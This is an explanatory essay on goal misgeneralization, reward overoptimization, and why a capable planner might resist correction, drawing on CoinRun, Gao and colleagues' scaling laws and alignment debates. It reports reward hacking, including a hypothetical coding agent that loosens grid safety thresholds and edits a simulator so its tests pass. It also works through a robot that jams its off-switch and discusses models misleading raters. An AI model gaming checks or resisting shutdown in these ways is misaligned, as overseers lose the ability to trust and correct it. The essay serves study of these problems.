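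Their language-model example involves no training on the task. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then gives the answer. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples included questions, so they fit the goal of always asking something first, although the prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. Gopher dates from 2021, so this isn't much evidence about current models, but it shows that a handful of examples can leave a goal ambiguous, just as millions of training steps can.

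### Training that separates the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and the proxy differ. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, even far from where any had appeared in training.

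Training levels have to vary in ways that separate the intended goal from the alternatives. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, but different obstacles don't help an agent distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Even relevant variation may not be enough if there is too little of it. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged it. The agent improved, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

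*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough. Suppose this share is α, and the reward available in any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal is already within that margin. For example, if 2% of levels distinguish the goals and training stops within 0.05 of the best average, it may never correct the goal.

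The researchers then trained agents in three small maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels (α) from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal only when that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

Their alternative is to choose levels by the agent's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, it has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those levels. In theory this solves the problem, because if no mix of levels can push the agent's average regret above ε, its average regret will be at most ε on whatever mix it meets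 later.

Real adversaries first have to find the distinguishing levels. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, training with every adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The best adversary could edit levels and was given the highest achievable score for each one. It worked well in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Without those scores, it had to estimate regret from the best score the agent had reached on each level. In the keys-and-chests task, it then did worse than ordinary training because the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance on the distinguishing levels.

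Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that the method will improve as AI does, since more capable systems should be better at finding revealing situations. However, the method requires designers to supply the correct reward in those situations. This is easy when the goal is cheese, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a case where it isn't. An AI is trained to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could learn to predict which code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the engineer would label incorrectly. If training includes such mistakes and they follow a pattern that the AI can learn, any agent that gets the best possible score predicts the engineer's answers. More varied training can then make things worse,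 unless the designers also improve the labels.

### What the demonstrations are evidence for

The 2022 list of nine arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment includes demonstrations like CoinRun, but only as weak support. Shah and colleagues are similarly cautious, because they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization. Their agent that followed a bot to coloured spheres is an exception, because this behaviour appeared in a system built for another purpose. They suggest a more systematic test that varies features after training that were fixed during it and counts how often this leads to a wrong goal.

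Another reason these experiments can't show that skills generalize *further* than goals is that they tested goals harder than skills. In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin but left the physics, obstacles and monsters alone, so it isn't surprising that the agent's skills survived. A fair comparison would need changes that challenge skills and goals to a similar degree.

Langosco and colleagues' Procgen agents had no explicit world models, which is a more serious limitation for the claim about world models. They were feedforward networks, which map each image directly to an action and keep no memory of earlier images. The researchers say that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function, but they observed only that the agents could still run, jump and dodge. An agent could retain those skills without being able to predict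 the results of its actions. The theorem from Richens and colleagues doesn't imply that these agents had world models, because it applies to agents that can pursue many different goals on instruction, and these agents learned only one task.

We can't rule out that the CoinRun agents learned something like a world model, even without an explicit one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies another agent with no explicit model, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network's internal state contained readable plans for the boxes' routes. The agent still formed plans that connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six of each, more than it had seen in training. This finding may not carry over to the CoinRun agents, because the Sokoban agent's network was recurrent and could keep working on a plan from step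 to step.

### Agents with an explicit world model

Some experiments on agents that do learn a world model address the question more directly. In a test called LoCA, short for local change adaptation, an agent first learns to reach the better of two targets. The researchers then lower the reward at that target to 1, making it the worse one, and let the agent gather new experience only near that target. The agent's actions still have the same effects, so it should be able to correct one reward estimate and then head for the other target from anywhere.

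*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that two agents with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, failed to do this. DreamerV2 learns from a store of past experience. When the old experience stayed in the store, the agent kept overestimating the reward at the first target, and when the researchers emptied the store, the agent forgot the rewards everywhere else. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero did better than a simple method without a model in an earlier version of the test, but was still well short of ideal.

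*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) fixed these failures by deleting only the outdated experience from around the change. DreamerV2 then correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target, and both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents adapted even faster with separate models for different parts of the environment.

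The LoCA results show that a reward estimate can be wrong even when the world's dynamics haven't changed. The agents' estimates were correct when learned and became wrong only because the researchers changed the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the intended reward stays the same, but the agent learns a different goal from the start.

Goals and skills can also be hard to separate in a planner that sets its own intermediate targets, because the planner has to estimate which targets it can reach with its own abilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because the planner is less likely to choose a bad target.

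A direct test would be to train an agent like DreamerV2 on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, then move the coin and measure the agent's predictions of movement and reward separately. If it still predicted movement accurately but expected its reward at the right-hand end, that would clearly show that its world model had generalized but its goal had not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a hypothetical agent of this kind to argue that if an agent's reward model is biased, improving its world model could make the problem worse.

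## What planning does with an accurate world model and a distorted goal

If a planner's scores contain errors, it tends to pick a plan whose score is too high, and the more plans it compares, the larger that error is likely to be. This happens even if the world model is perfect and the reward model is right on average.

### Choosing among noisy scores

Suppose a planner compares n plans. Each plan has a true value V, which the reward model estimates as V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a random plan is worth 0 on average.

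The sum V + X has a standard deviation of √2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 as the average highest of 10 standard normal draws, so the best score among 10 plans averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Values and errors have equal variance, so on average half of that score, about 1.09, is true value and the other half is error. With 1,000 plans, the highest draw averages about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The best score then averages about 4.58, with true value and error each contributing about 2.29.

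With more search, the chosen plan's error grows, but its true value also rises. Larger errors slow this improvement without reversing it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the plan chosen from 10 has a true value of 0.49, while the plan chosen from 1,000 has a true value of only 1.03 and an error of 9.2.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. They proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, the adjustment halves every score, which makes the planner's expectation accurate but doesn't change its choice. The choice can change if some scores are less reliable than others and the planner knows which.

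### When more search makes the outcome worse

Now suppose that for one plan in a thousand the reward model also makes a gross error. These errors vary so widely in size that the plan with the largest one always wins, whatever its true value. The average true value of the chosen plan is then:

| Plans compared | Normal errors only | With rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
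| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that none has a gross error. With 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the planner does no better than choosing at random.

This is a rough version of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold keeps rising. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the average true value of the plans above the threshold grows without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

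Developers usually restrain this kind of search by penalizing a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of each output before and after training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if errors in the score are heavy-tailed. The model can then raise its average score by any amount while producing the most overrated outputs so rarely that its KL divergence stays close to zero.

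Errors that are independent of a plan's true value can at worst bring the planner back to the value of a random plan. The planner can do worse than random only if the errors depend on true value, for example if the plans that the reward model overrates most are bad. Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can undo the benefit of search. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad plans but large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre plans, so a planner that searches hard enough picks one.

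Such errors are likely when outcomes are unfamiliar. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher far past the length where they stop being useful. A planner that searches for high scores will find these overlong answers.

### Measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when more optimization against a proxy score makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which responses the large model would score higher. Then they optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large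 one.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Either way, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The decline was smaller for larger reward models.

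Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes. The larger one did not overoptimize more, and both reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system will always exploit a flawed reward further, though they compared only two sizes.

The plan example shows that independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, so they also suspected errors that depend on true value. But they couldn't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the reward models from the 2022 experiments.

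Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n sampling with a flawed reward model, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly. The result depends on which answers the errors favour, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that it is largely determined by the reward model's accuracy among the very best answers.

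Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurements with newer models and varied the amount of training data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers used these to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory treats answers as independent normal draws, much like the plans above, and predicts a gain in true reward that grows roughly as

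√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K is around log M, the reward model has little more to offer, and further optimization risks overoptimizing. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

The formula closely fitted the highest true reward achieved with each reward model. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

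Other researchers have seen the same divergence in training runs on practical tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. After training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 examples, training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's training score stayed near 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces another case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

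Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

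In these experiments, a training algorithm or a sampler does the search. The results show what happens to a flawed score when it is optimized, but they don't show that the language model adopts that score as its own goal. A commenter on Kumar's 2022 list of arguments made a similar distinction, arguing that rewards change how a system thinks and that the resulting system need not be pursuing reward.

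### Errors in the world model

A plan's score depends on the planner's predictions as well as its rewards, so search also exploits errors in the world model. Smith and Winkler's argument applies regardless of where the errors come from.

Suppose the warehouse robot has tried each of 100 routes to the dock 20 times. Every route works 75% of the time, but some have better records by chance. If the robot picks the route with the best record, that route will have succeeded in about 96% of its past trials on average, but it will still work only 75% of the time. If the routes differ in quality, the robot may pick a bad route with a lucky record over a good one. This may be part of why MuZero's search did so badly without its learned policy in He and colleagues' experiments.

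Like the robot with the wrong map, a planner whose world model has errors becomes less competent at everything, including anything harmful.

In the plan example, a better world model makes a distorted goal less dangerous. If each score also includes a third standard normal variable, for errors in the world model, only a third of the winning score is true value on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about 1.87. Perfecting the world model raises this to 2.29, even though the reward model is as bad as before. A better world model is harmful only if it helps the planner reach outcomes that the reward model misjudges badly.

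*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows exactly how its environment works but maximizes a proxy reward that only approximates what its designers want. In one example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either.

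Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†. This threshold lies between the value of an agent that knows nothing, which is useless but fairly safe, and the much lower value of a capable agent that optimizes an unrelated reward. They proved that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

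I ≥ D(V†, q) / p

Here q is the average value of optimizing an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V† and q. The number p measures how attainable particular outcomes are. Each outcome has an average, over possible environments, of a capable agent's best chance of bringing it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

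If V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. That isn't much, so the theorem is alarming only if the real numbers are far more extreme, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any given one is unlikely to be attainable.

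The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known groups of equally valuable outcomes, but nothing the agent learns about one group applies to another. Human preferences have much more structure. An agent that learned why people object to one blackout could probably work out that they would object to many other failures.

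### Whether the goal is a separate part

The theorem also assumes that once we know the designers' true preferences, the proxy reward gives no further information about the environment. In other words, what the agent knows about the world doesn't shape its goal. The assumption fits Sobal and colleagues' planner, which got a new task when the researchers flipped the sign of its score. It also roughly fits an agent like DreamerV2, which learns to predict rewards as well as what happens next.

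Language models are different because fine-tuning adjusts the same network that learned to predict text in pretraining. Some methods fine-tune the model directly on human preferences, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), also described how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' answers. So overoptimization can happen even when there is no separate reward model to replace.

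One argument against the claim on Kumar's list is that perfect planning is computationally intractable, so the kinds of intelligence we can build may not resemble it and may have no obvious division into goals and capabilities. This is a good reason not to take the three-part planner too literally, but it isn't much reassurance, because the CoinRun agents didn't divide neatly into these parts either and still ran skilfully past the coin.

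The second argument is that capable systems may not need strong goals. People care about many things, and most people don't try to push the world towards a single simple objective. A physics simulator or a chip-design system can be valuable without goals outside its narrow field.

The table above shows why weak goals could help. When the goal has rare gross errors, a planner that compares 100 plans does better than one that compares 10,000. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information about the true reward can still improve on the know-nothing agent if optimization is limited enough. But limiting optimization limits how useful the system can be, and Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

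### Goals made of concepts

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay suggested that if a system's goal uses the same concepts as its world model, the goal might generalize as far as those concepts do. The commenter argued that people form concepts to recognize the same thing in situations that look different, so a goal that refers to a concept should carry over better than one that refers to sensory features, such as "reach the blue wall." A robot that understands charging and has the goal of charging can recognize a dock it has never seen before.

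The commenter proposed giving AI systems goals in natural language, or getting a trained system to think about something like human flourishing and then attaching high value to that concept. Both methods assume that the system already has the right concept and that the developers can identify it. Training alone may not lead the system to value the right concept, because a robot can have concepts of both walls and docks and still value the wrong one.

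There is weak evidence that larger models depend less on superficial features. The 2024 study of fine-tuning without a reward model found that models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. However, a concept that works in ordinary cases may fail in the unusual cases that an intensive search finds.

Experiments with rubrics are a partial test. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer, which another language model uses to score answers during training. The goal is therefore already in words, and the scoring model can use everything it learned in pretraining to interpret them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards outside the training distribution that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models.

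*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one cause. Across the 12,956 criteria it analyzed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria about what to avoid, such as false statements. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

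The rubrics may have given too little weight to avoiding false statements, so that a model could gain more by adding things. If so, the judge's concept of a false statement need not have broken down. A goal put into words can still be incomplete, even if every word in it generalizes well.

An agent built on a language model may also get its goals from more than one source. Its developers can state some in words, while its training leaves it with others that nobody stated. The commenter expected the two kinds to mix or compete as the agent works out its goals, and compared this to a teenager weighing biological drives against the ideals they were taught. The commenter thought purely unstated goals would probably go badly, but was unsure how a mixture would go.

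## Why mistaken beliefs get corrected and mistaken goals may not

A planner's search can exploit errors in its world model as well as errors in its goal. Anyone who expects goals to fail where world models stay accurate therefore needs a reason to think that errors in the goal last longer.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the goal

Yudkowsky's 2022 list for MIRI gives the best-known reason: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts a network to reduce its error. If the warehouse robot expects to cross the loading area 90% of the time and manages only 70%, ordinary trips expose the error and training reduces it. Yudkowsky adds that training also repairs a faulty way of forming beliefs, since that leads to bad predictions too. But a preference for the blue wall over the dock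 causes no error while the two stand together, so gradient descent doesn't correct it.

Suppose the robot has two theories about its steering. Under the first, a "left" command turns it left 90% of the time, and under the second, only 10% of the time. It starts with even odds, tries the command three times and turns left each time. Each left turn is nine times more likely under the first theory, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favor of that theory become 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.86%.

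Suppose the robot is also unsure whether its designers want it to reach the dock or the wall. It would have turned left just as often whichever goal they intended, so each observation multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them even. While the dock stands beside the wall, the rewards don't distinguish the two goals either, however many trips the robot makes. If the dock were moved and someone scored the robot's next trip, that single score could settle the question.

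Beliefs don't always have this advantage. Training can't show which of two theories of the dynamics is right if they agree on every training trip, as with the red lamp and the pallet. But once the lamp stops working, a robot that relied on it can learn from hitting a pallet it didn't expect, whereas wanting the wall never leads to such a surprise.

This argument holds only for an agent that keeps learning after training. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on Manhattan's shortest routes, and it got lost after small detours. Its failures did not lead to any corrections because nobody was still training it.

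### When people supply the feedback

Kumar's 2022 list, *Will capabilities generalise more*, includes the counterargument that developers also train models on preference data (records of which answers people prefer), which corrects bad behaviour much as contact with reality corrects bad predictions. Companies already put a lot of effort into examples of safe behaviour. Better models will help produce more of them, and eventually the examples may be numerous and varied enough to constrain even superhuman systems.

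Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and try them on a target model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Their best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks.

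So feedback on behaviour can generalize beyond the cases it covers. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks measure them, so that no fallible human had to judge whether a fix worked. Yudkowsky worries about cases where a human must judge, because raters make systematic errors that a model can learn, as the engineer does when mislabelling subtly flawed code.

Suppose each rating is an answer's true quality, plus a bonus of 1 if the answer sounds confident, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 10,000 ratings reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the bonus at 1, so a reward model trained on more data learns the bonus more accurately instead of correcting for it.

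Raters are most likely to miss problems on hard tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that AI systems' outputs on very hard tasks were quite often extremely misleading, and that the systems sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The report is based on one person's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models that newer ones have since overtaken, and includes no measurements.

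In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones. According to a comment on the post, the misaligned behaviour that training had accidentally produced so far was easy to detect because the models wrote out their bad reasoning. This is one reason for worry, since training that removes visible misbehaviour might not remove a kind that is harder to see.

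According to *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the most central challenge is that nobody can safely and directly test whether an advanced AI's motivations are right. For example, we can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see whether it would. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including such decisions in training anyway, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if the opportunity arose. This might reduce the distribution shift by making some of these decisions familiar to the AI. *Broadening the training set for alignment* also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

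### Wentworth and Turner on what feedback does

In the comments on Kumar's list, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that developers can't solve the problem in the usual proposed way, by noticing how their feedback fails, fixing it and trying again. Human approval is an easy signal to use, but it fails under enough optimization. Whatever developers use to notice those failures is then the real feedback signal, he said, and it is flawed too, since people often can't tell where something went wrong even in hindsight. In his view, aligning a strong optimizer would therefore take something fundamentally different from feedback.

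Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed that rewards have to be safe to maximize, arguing that they change how an AI thinks and need not become its goal. In Turner's example, an AI says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. Penalizing the lie weakens the patterns of thought that produced it. The AI might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. The important question is then which rewards reliably produce the right kind of thinking.

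Kumar tried to restate the disagreement by suggesting that successful training should produce a system that pursues positive feedback. Turner rejected this, pointing out that people learn from reward throughout their lives but don't generally become reward maximizers.

Wentworth answered that the argument was about whatever signal the designers ultimately use to judge how well the AI is doing, not about the reward. After the two talked in person, Turner agreed with a narrower claim, that developers can't get alignment just by checking whether an AI does good things, or by adjusting a series of agents according to how aligned they seem, unless they have a theory for interpreting what they see. Turner still didn't accept that human approval would obviously fail when used as a reward.

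Both views can be right. A reward can shape a good goal without measuring it perfectly, as Turner says, but the designers still need to know whether the reward has shaped a good goal.

Wentworth also said that almost any feedback on a hard enough task selects for capability. The designers can therefore be wrong about what they are rewarding and still get a more capable system.

### One kind of competence and many possible goals

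Soares explains this by describing general competence as an attractor, a state that training tends towards from many starting points, and the goal as a free parameter. He thinks the attractor exists because a simple logical structure underlies accurate and useful thinking. In the three-part planner, better predictions and better search help with almost any reward function, so training improves both, whichever reward function the planner has.

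Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that corrects two faults in its system. It trains the system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let operators shut it down. Both corrections work at first. Soares expects only the first to survive a large gain in capability, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, while being shut down gets in the way of most goals.

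But values may have an attractor of their own. One commenter argued that an agent trained on a complex reward will acquire many values, each tied to the situations in which it formed, and that some will conflict. To act coherently, the agent has to weigh them against each other and look for cases where a proposed compromise gives an unacceptable result. Moral philosophers do much the same when they test a theory with counterexamples. The commenter suspected that this attractor is even stronger than the one for capability, but expected corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to generalize very badly.

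This makes it plausible that agents with mixed values will reconcile them in similar ways. It is a weaker reason to expect the result the designers wanted, because the agent judges each compromise by the values it already has. An agent that starts out valuing honesty and one that starts out valuing approval could both reflect carefully and end up disagreeing. Yudkowsky likewise says there are many goals an agent could hold and still endorse after reflection.

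Kumar's list also puts the argument in terms of simplicity. If training favours simple solutions, it should find general intelligence before alignment, because the laws of intelligence are shorter than any specification of "doing what the principal means". The laws that govern the world are also simpler than human values.

A common way to express a preference for simplicity is to assign a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L) to a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe. If the intended goal takes 20 more bits to describe than a proxy, the odds start at about a million to one against it. Seven observations that are each nine times as likely under the intended goal as under the proxy are enough to overcome this, since 9⁷ is about 4.8 million. But if every observation fits both goals equally well, the odds never improve.

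A long description therefore makes something much harder to learn only when evidence is scarce. World models that include street maps and local customs are long too, but systems learn these details because so much of their data depends on them. The argument also counts the full description of human values as part of the goal's length, but a system that already understood those values might need only a short pointer to that knowledge.

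### Why a capable planner may resist correction

Feedback can also fail because the agent avoids it. Suppose the robot is planning its 20-step route to the wall, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off just before it arrives. The plan's value falls from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.56. Jamming the switch first takes 5 more steps and gives a value of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The robot therefore jams the switch, even though its scoring has no term for the switch or for its own survival.

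The designers could give the robot a reward of c whenever someone switches it off. The original plan is then worth 0.56 + 0.2c. If c is below 0.70, jamming the switch is still better. If c is above 0.70 and the robot can easily get itself switched off before it sets out, doing so is the best plan. The robot has no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown only when c is exactly 0.70, and that figure would change with the route.

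Yudkowsky reports that MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. He compares training a capable planner to accept correction with training a system that is good at arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Such an exception may hold on the training problems but fail on new ones.

An agent with the right goal would also protect it, so the same tendency can work in the designers' favour. An AI that wants to stay aligned has a reason to help its designers find its faults. But they have to give it that goal first, while it can still be corrected.

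Kumar's list includes using AI capabilities for oversight. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. Overseers have some advantages, such as being able to look inside the system and test it in simulated situations. One commenter on the list was mildly optimistic about these methods because better AI improves both the attempts to fool raters and the help they get.

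Wentworth objected that helping people see through deception would have to be easier than deceiving them in nearly all cases, because a hostile optimizer would look for the exceptions. The commenter replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. That is a good answer to the worry that human preferences are too confused to learn, but it addresses deception less well, because people can object to a plan only if they understand what it will do. The commenter acknowledged that the methods are meant to ensure this understanding.

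### Repairing errors of skill and errors of value

Lucius Bushnaq extended the case in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 post written at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Bushnaq argues that training environments are almost never quite what their designers think, because of bugs, contaminated labels and strategies nobody considered, but that models usually become more capable anyway. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would be bad at recalling the weather, but it would still know more than before. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a model smarter.

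A small mistake can matter more for alignment. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training selects for agreeableness. Bushnaq also imagines an AI with something like human empathy working through millions of maths problems. It might spend a few extra steps wondering whether this is the best thing it could be doing, and so lose out to an AI with a stranger goal that doesn't distract it. Training could then select against the right goal even without a distribution shift.

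A reasonable objection to the empathy example is that training's margin of error, which let wrong goals survive in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, can also protect a right goal that slightly lowers reward. If the empathetic AI spent only 0.03% of its steps on these worries, training might not be precise enough to remove them. The agreeableness example is harder to dismiss, since raters may reward agreeable answers often and strongly.

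Bushnaq's other main argument is about what happens after training. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. The model has also learned how to calculate logarithms, so it gets the other digits right. Later it uses a wrong answer in a program that models a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. The model looks for the error, finds the logarithm and tries again without assuming that the answer starts with a 2. It does this without being told to, because the mistake was interfering with its goal.

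Suppose developers train a model to be nice, but it sometimes gets a better score by flattering the rater. It ends up valuing things that seem nice, and also wanting to make people psychologically dependent on it. This second desire doesn't make a program fail to run, as a mistaken belief about code can. The model may still notice the desire, but can judge it only by the values it has. It might decide to drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge them into a new trait.

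A model could also want to have the values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct its own faults. Bushnaq accepts this, but replies that the trainers must first instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires.

Bushnaq supports the contrast with examples but no experiments. Self-correction of skills also has limits. It works only if the model can still reason well enough to detect the error, and a model that never checks the bridge may keep its habit indefinitely. Agents also have little reason to correct beliefs that don't affect whether they achieve their goals. The argument is most convincing for an agent that pursues long projects and gets clear results from them, so it is more relevant to AI agents that write and test software than to a network that plays one game with fixed weights.

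### Learning a goal from people's reactions

The robot in the earlier Bayesian example was left with even odds on whether the intended goal was the dock or the wall, but a person's reactions could change them. Suppose the dock has moved and the robot sets off towards the wall. It believes that a supervisor will say "no" 90% of the time if the dock is the intended goal and 10% of the time if the wall is. If the supervisor says "no" on each of three trips, the same arithmetic as for the steering gives odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the dock.

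This works only if the designers built the robot to treat its goal as something it doesn't know yet. A robot with a fixed goal of reaching the wall can receive the same objections and become just as sure that the supervisor wants it at the dock. That knowledge goes into its world model, where it can help the robot predict when someone will interfere, but the robot's scores stay the same.

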